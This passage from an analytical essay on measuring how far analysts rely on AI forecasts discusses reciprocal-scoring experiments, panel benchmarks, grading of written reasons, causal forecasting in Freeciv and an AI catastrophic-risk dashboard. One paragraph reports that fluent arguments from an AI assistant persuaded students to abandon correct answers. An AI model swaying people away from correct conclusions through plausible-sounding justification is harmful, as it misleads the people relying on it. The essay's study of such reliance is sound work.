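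Today people would probably do the quick search by asking a chatbot. Members of both groups can ask the same one and guess that the others have too. The chatbot's forecast then becomes an easy number to coordinate on, and people may enter it to win the prize without believing it. Reciprocal scoring could therefore create the reliance a researcher wants to measure, unless the comparison group works without AI.

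Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, which would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to compete for a prize for accuracy, compete for one for matching a panel of superforecasters, or enter a random draw. Errors are in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average, and lower is better.

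| | Prize for accuracy | Prize for matching the panel | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, central estimate | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Median error, full range of estimates | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| Mean error, central estimate | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

The test found no difference between the two kinds of prize on central estimates (p = 0.40). The prize for accuracy worked slightly better on the full range (p = 0.03). The means give weaker support, since the 0.12 advantage over the random draw is just short of statistical significance by a simple calculation.

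A larger reservation is that the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for an accuracy prize on questions that would soon resolve, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to look for the truth. On a question about intentions, neither group would have an outcome to check their answers against.

In the second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 under 11 separate policies and two combinations of policies. The forecasters converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues say hold up in hindsight. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because the scoring rewarded it.

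Secret information is a particular problem for intelligence work, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't apply to a report that only three officials may read. An agency would have to give both groups the same access or accept that the method discourages analysts from using their best evidence.

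Where a suitable panel exists, its median could serve as a provisional standard for reliance. Suppose an analyst gives S a 20% probability, sees a machine forecast of 50% for S itself and moves to 30%, while the panel's median is 40%. If the panel is right, the best weight on the machine was 20/30, or 0.67, and the analyst's weight of 0.33 was too low. Unlike a single yes-or-no outcome, a panel's median can show that partial reliance was best. But if the panel and the machine share a mistaken theory of country A, an analyst who adopts the mistake will appear to have relied on the machine appropriately.

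### Judging the reasons along with the forecast

Two analysts can both forecast 30%, one after weighing a machine's evidence and the other after averaging their own estimate with the machine's. Their written reasons may reveal this difference. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues propose a competition within each team, mainly to discourage laziness, in which outside judges grade the reasons for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* goes further by proposing to score forecasters on how well they predict which explanations other forecasters will find insightful.

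There is less evidence for this than for reciprocal scoring, because the experiment with 1,284 people scored only numbers. Its weakness is that judges may reward good writing. Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models share a talent for "plausible self-justification". Fluent arguments from an AI assistant persuaded students to abandon correct answers, and judges reading a paragraph that an analyst borrowed from a model may be no harder to persuade.

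In a reliance study, analysts could write their reasons before and after seeing the machine's answer, and judges could grade both versions without knowing which was which. The judges should check the facts separately from the argument. The grades would credit an analyst who adds a sound consideration from the machine's explanation but moves away from its forecast, whereas weight on advice would not. Each text would need several judges. If two judges' grades correlate at 0.4, the average of four judges' grades has a reliability of about 0.73, which is good enough for comparing groups but rather low for assessing one person.

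### How far AI accuracy falls on unusual questions

How far people should rely on machines for these less conventional questions depends on how well machines answer them. AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander, who talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, says their next task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions. On conditional questions, the researchers thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually. They wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. In November 2026, a benchmark that should give a better answer was a few months away.

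To answer a causal question, a machine can consider many possible combinations of conditions and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander says nobody has studied how well it works.

The institute plans to test causal forecasting in *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what that decision caused. Alexander suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions may be similar in the game and in the real world. This assumption is optimistic, because real governments can hide their intentions in ways a game may not reproduce. Even so, the game would give researchers who study reliance a way to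 check causal judgments, which they have lacked. Participants could judge whether an alliance prevented a war, see a machine's estimate and revise their own. Researchers could then replay the game a thousand times without the alliance to see whose estimate was closer.

AI progress is the third item on the agenda, and good forecasters have a poor record on it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one. One miss is weak evidence, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Some experts told Alexander that AI progress is not really an exception. But if it is an exception, a forecaster's record on elections and exchange rates is a poor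 reason to trust them on a subject that is changing unusually fast, and the same may be true of an AI forecaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes machine forecasts that nobody can score soon. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models. In September, the models' median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while experts answering a similar question gave 2%. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so an analyst who consulted only one could get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

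The dashboard also has conditional forecasts. When the models assumed faster AI progress over the next six months, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Researchers can check such forecasts for coherence long before 2030. Each model also forecasts the risk if progress is above or below its own median expectation. Each case has a 50% chance by definition, so the two conditional forecasts should average to the unconditional one. If they don't, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and analysts have reason to give them less weight.

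### Proposals for a new government program

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence hire a federally funded research center, such as one run by MITRE or RAND, to pilot a new crowd-forecasting program. Officials who will use the forecasts would help write the questions, and reviewers would check that each question was suitable for forecasting and relevant to policy. The program would have a faster process for adding questions in a crisis. The memo presents the program as a complement to traditional analysis because agency politics helped defeat earlier attempts. Ciocca and colleagues, who interviewed policymakers, analysts and platform developers for Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, recommend that a new platform use explicit percentages.

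Involving officials could have a benefit that forecast scores don't measure. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires, which people skip when they ask a machine for the number. An official who has to say which events would change their mind about country A has done some of that thinking, whether or not they later follow the forecast.

The memo also calls for a review of how forecasts influenced decisions. Such a review could measure reliance only if the program had recorded each official's probability for the strategic judgment, and how strongly they thought the indicator bore on it, before showing them any forecast.
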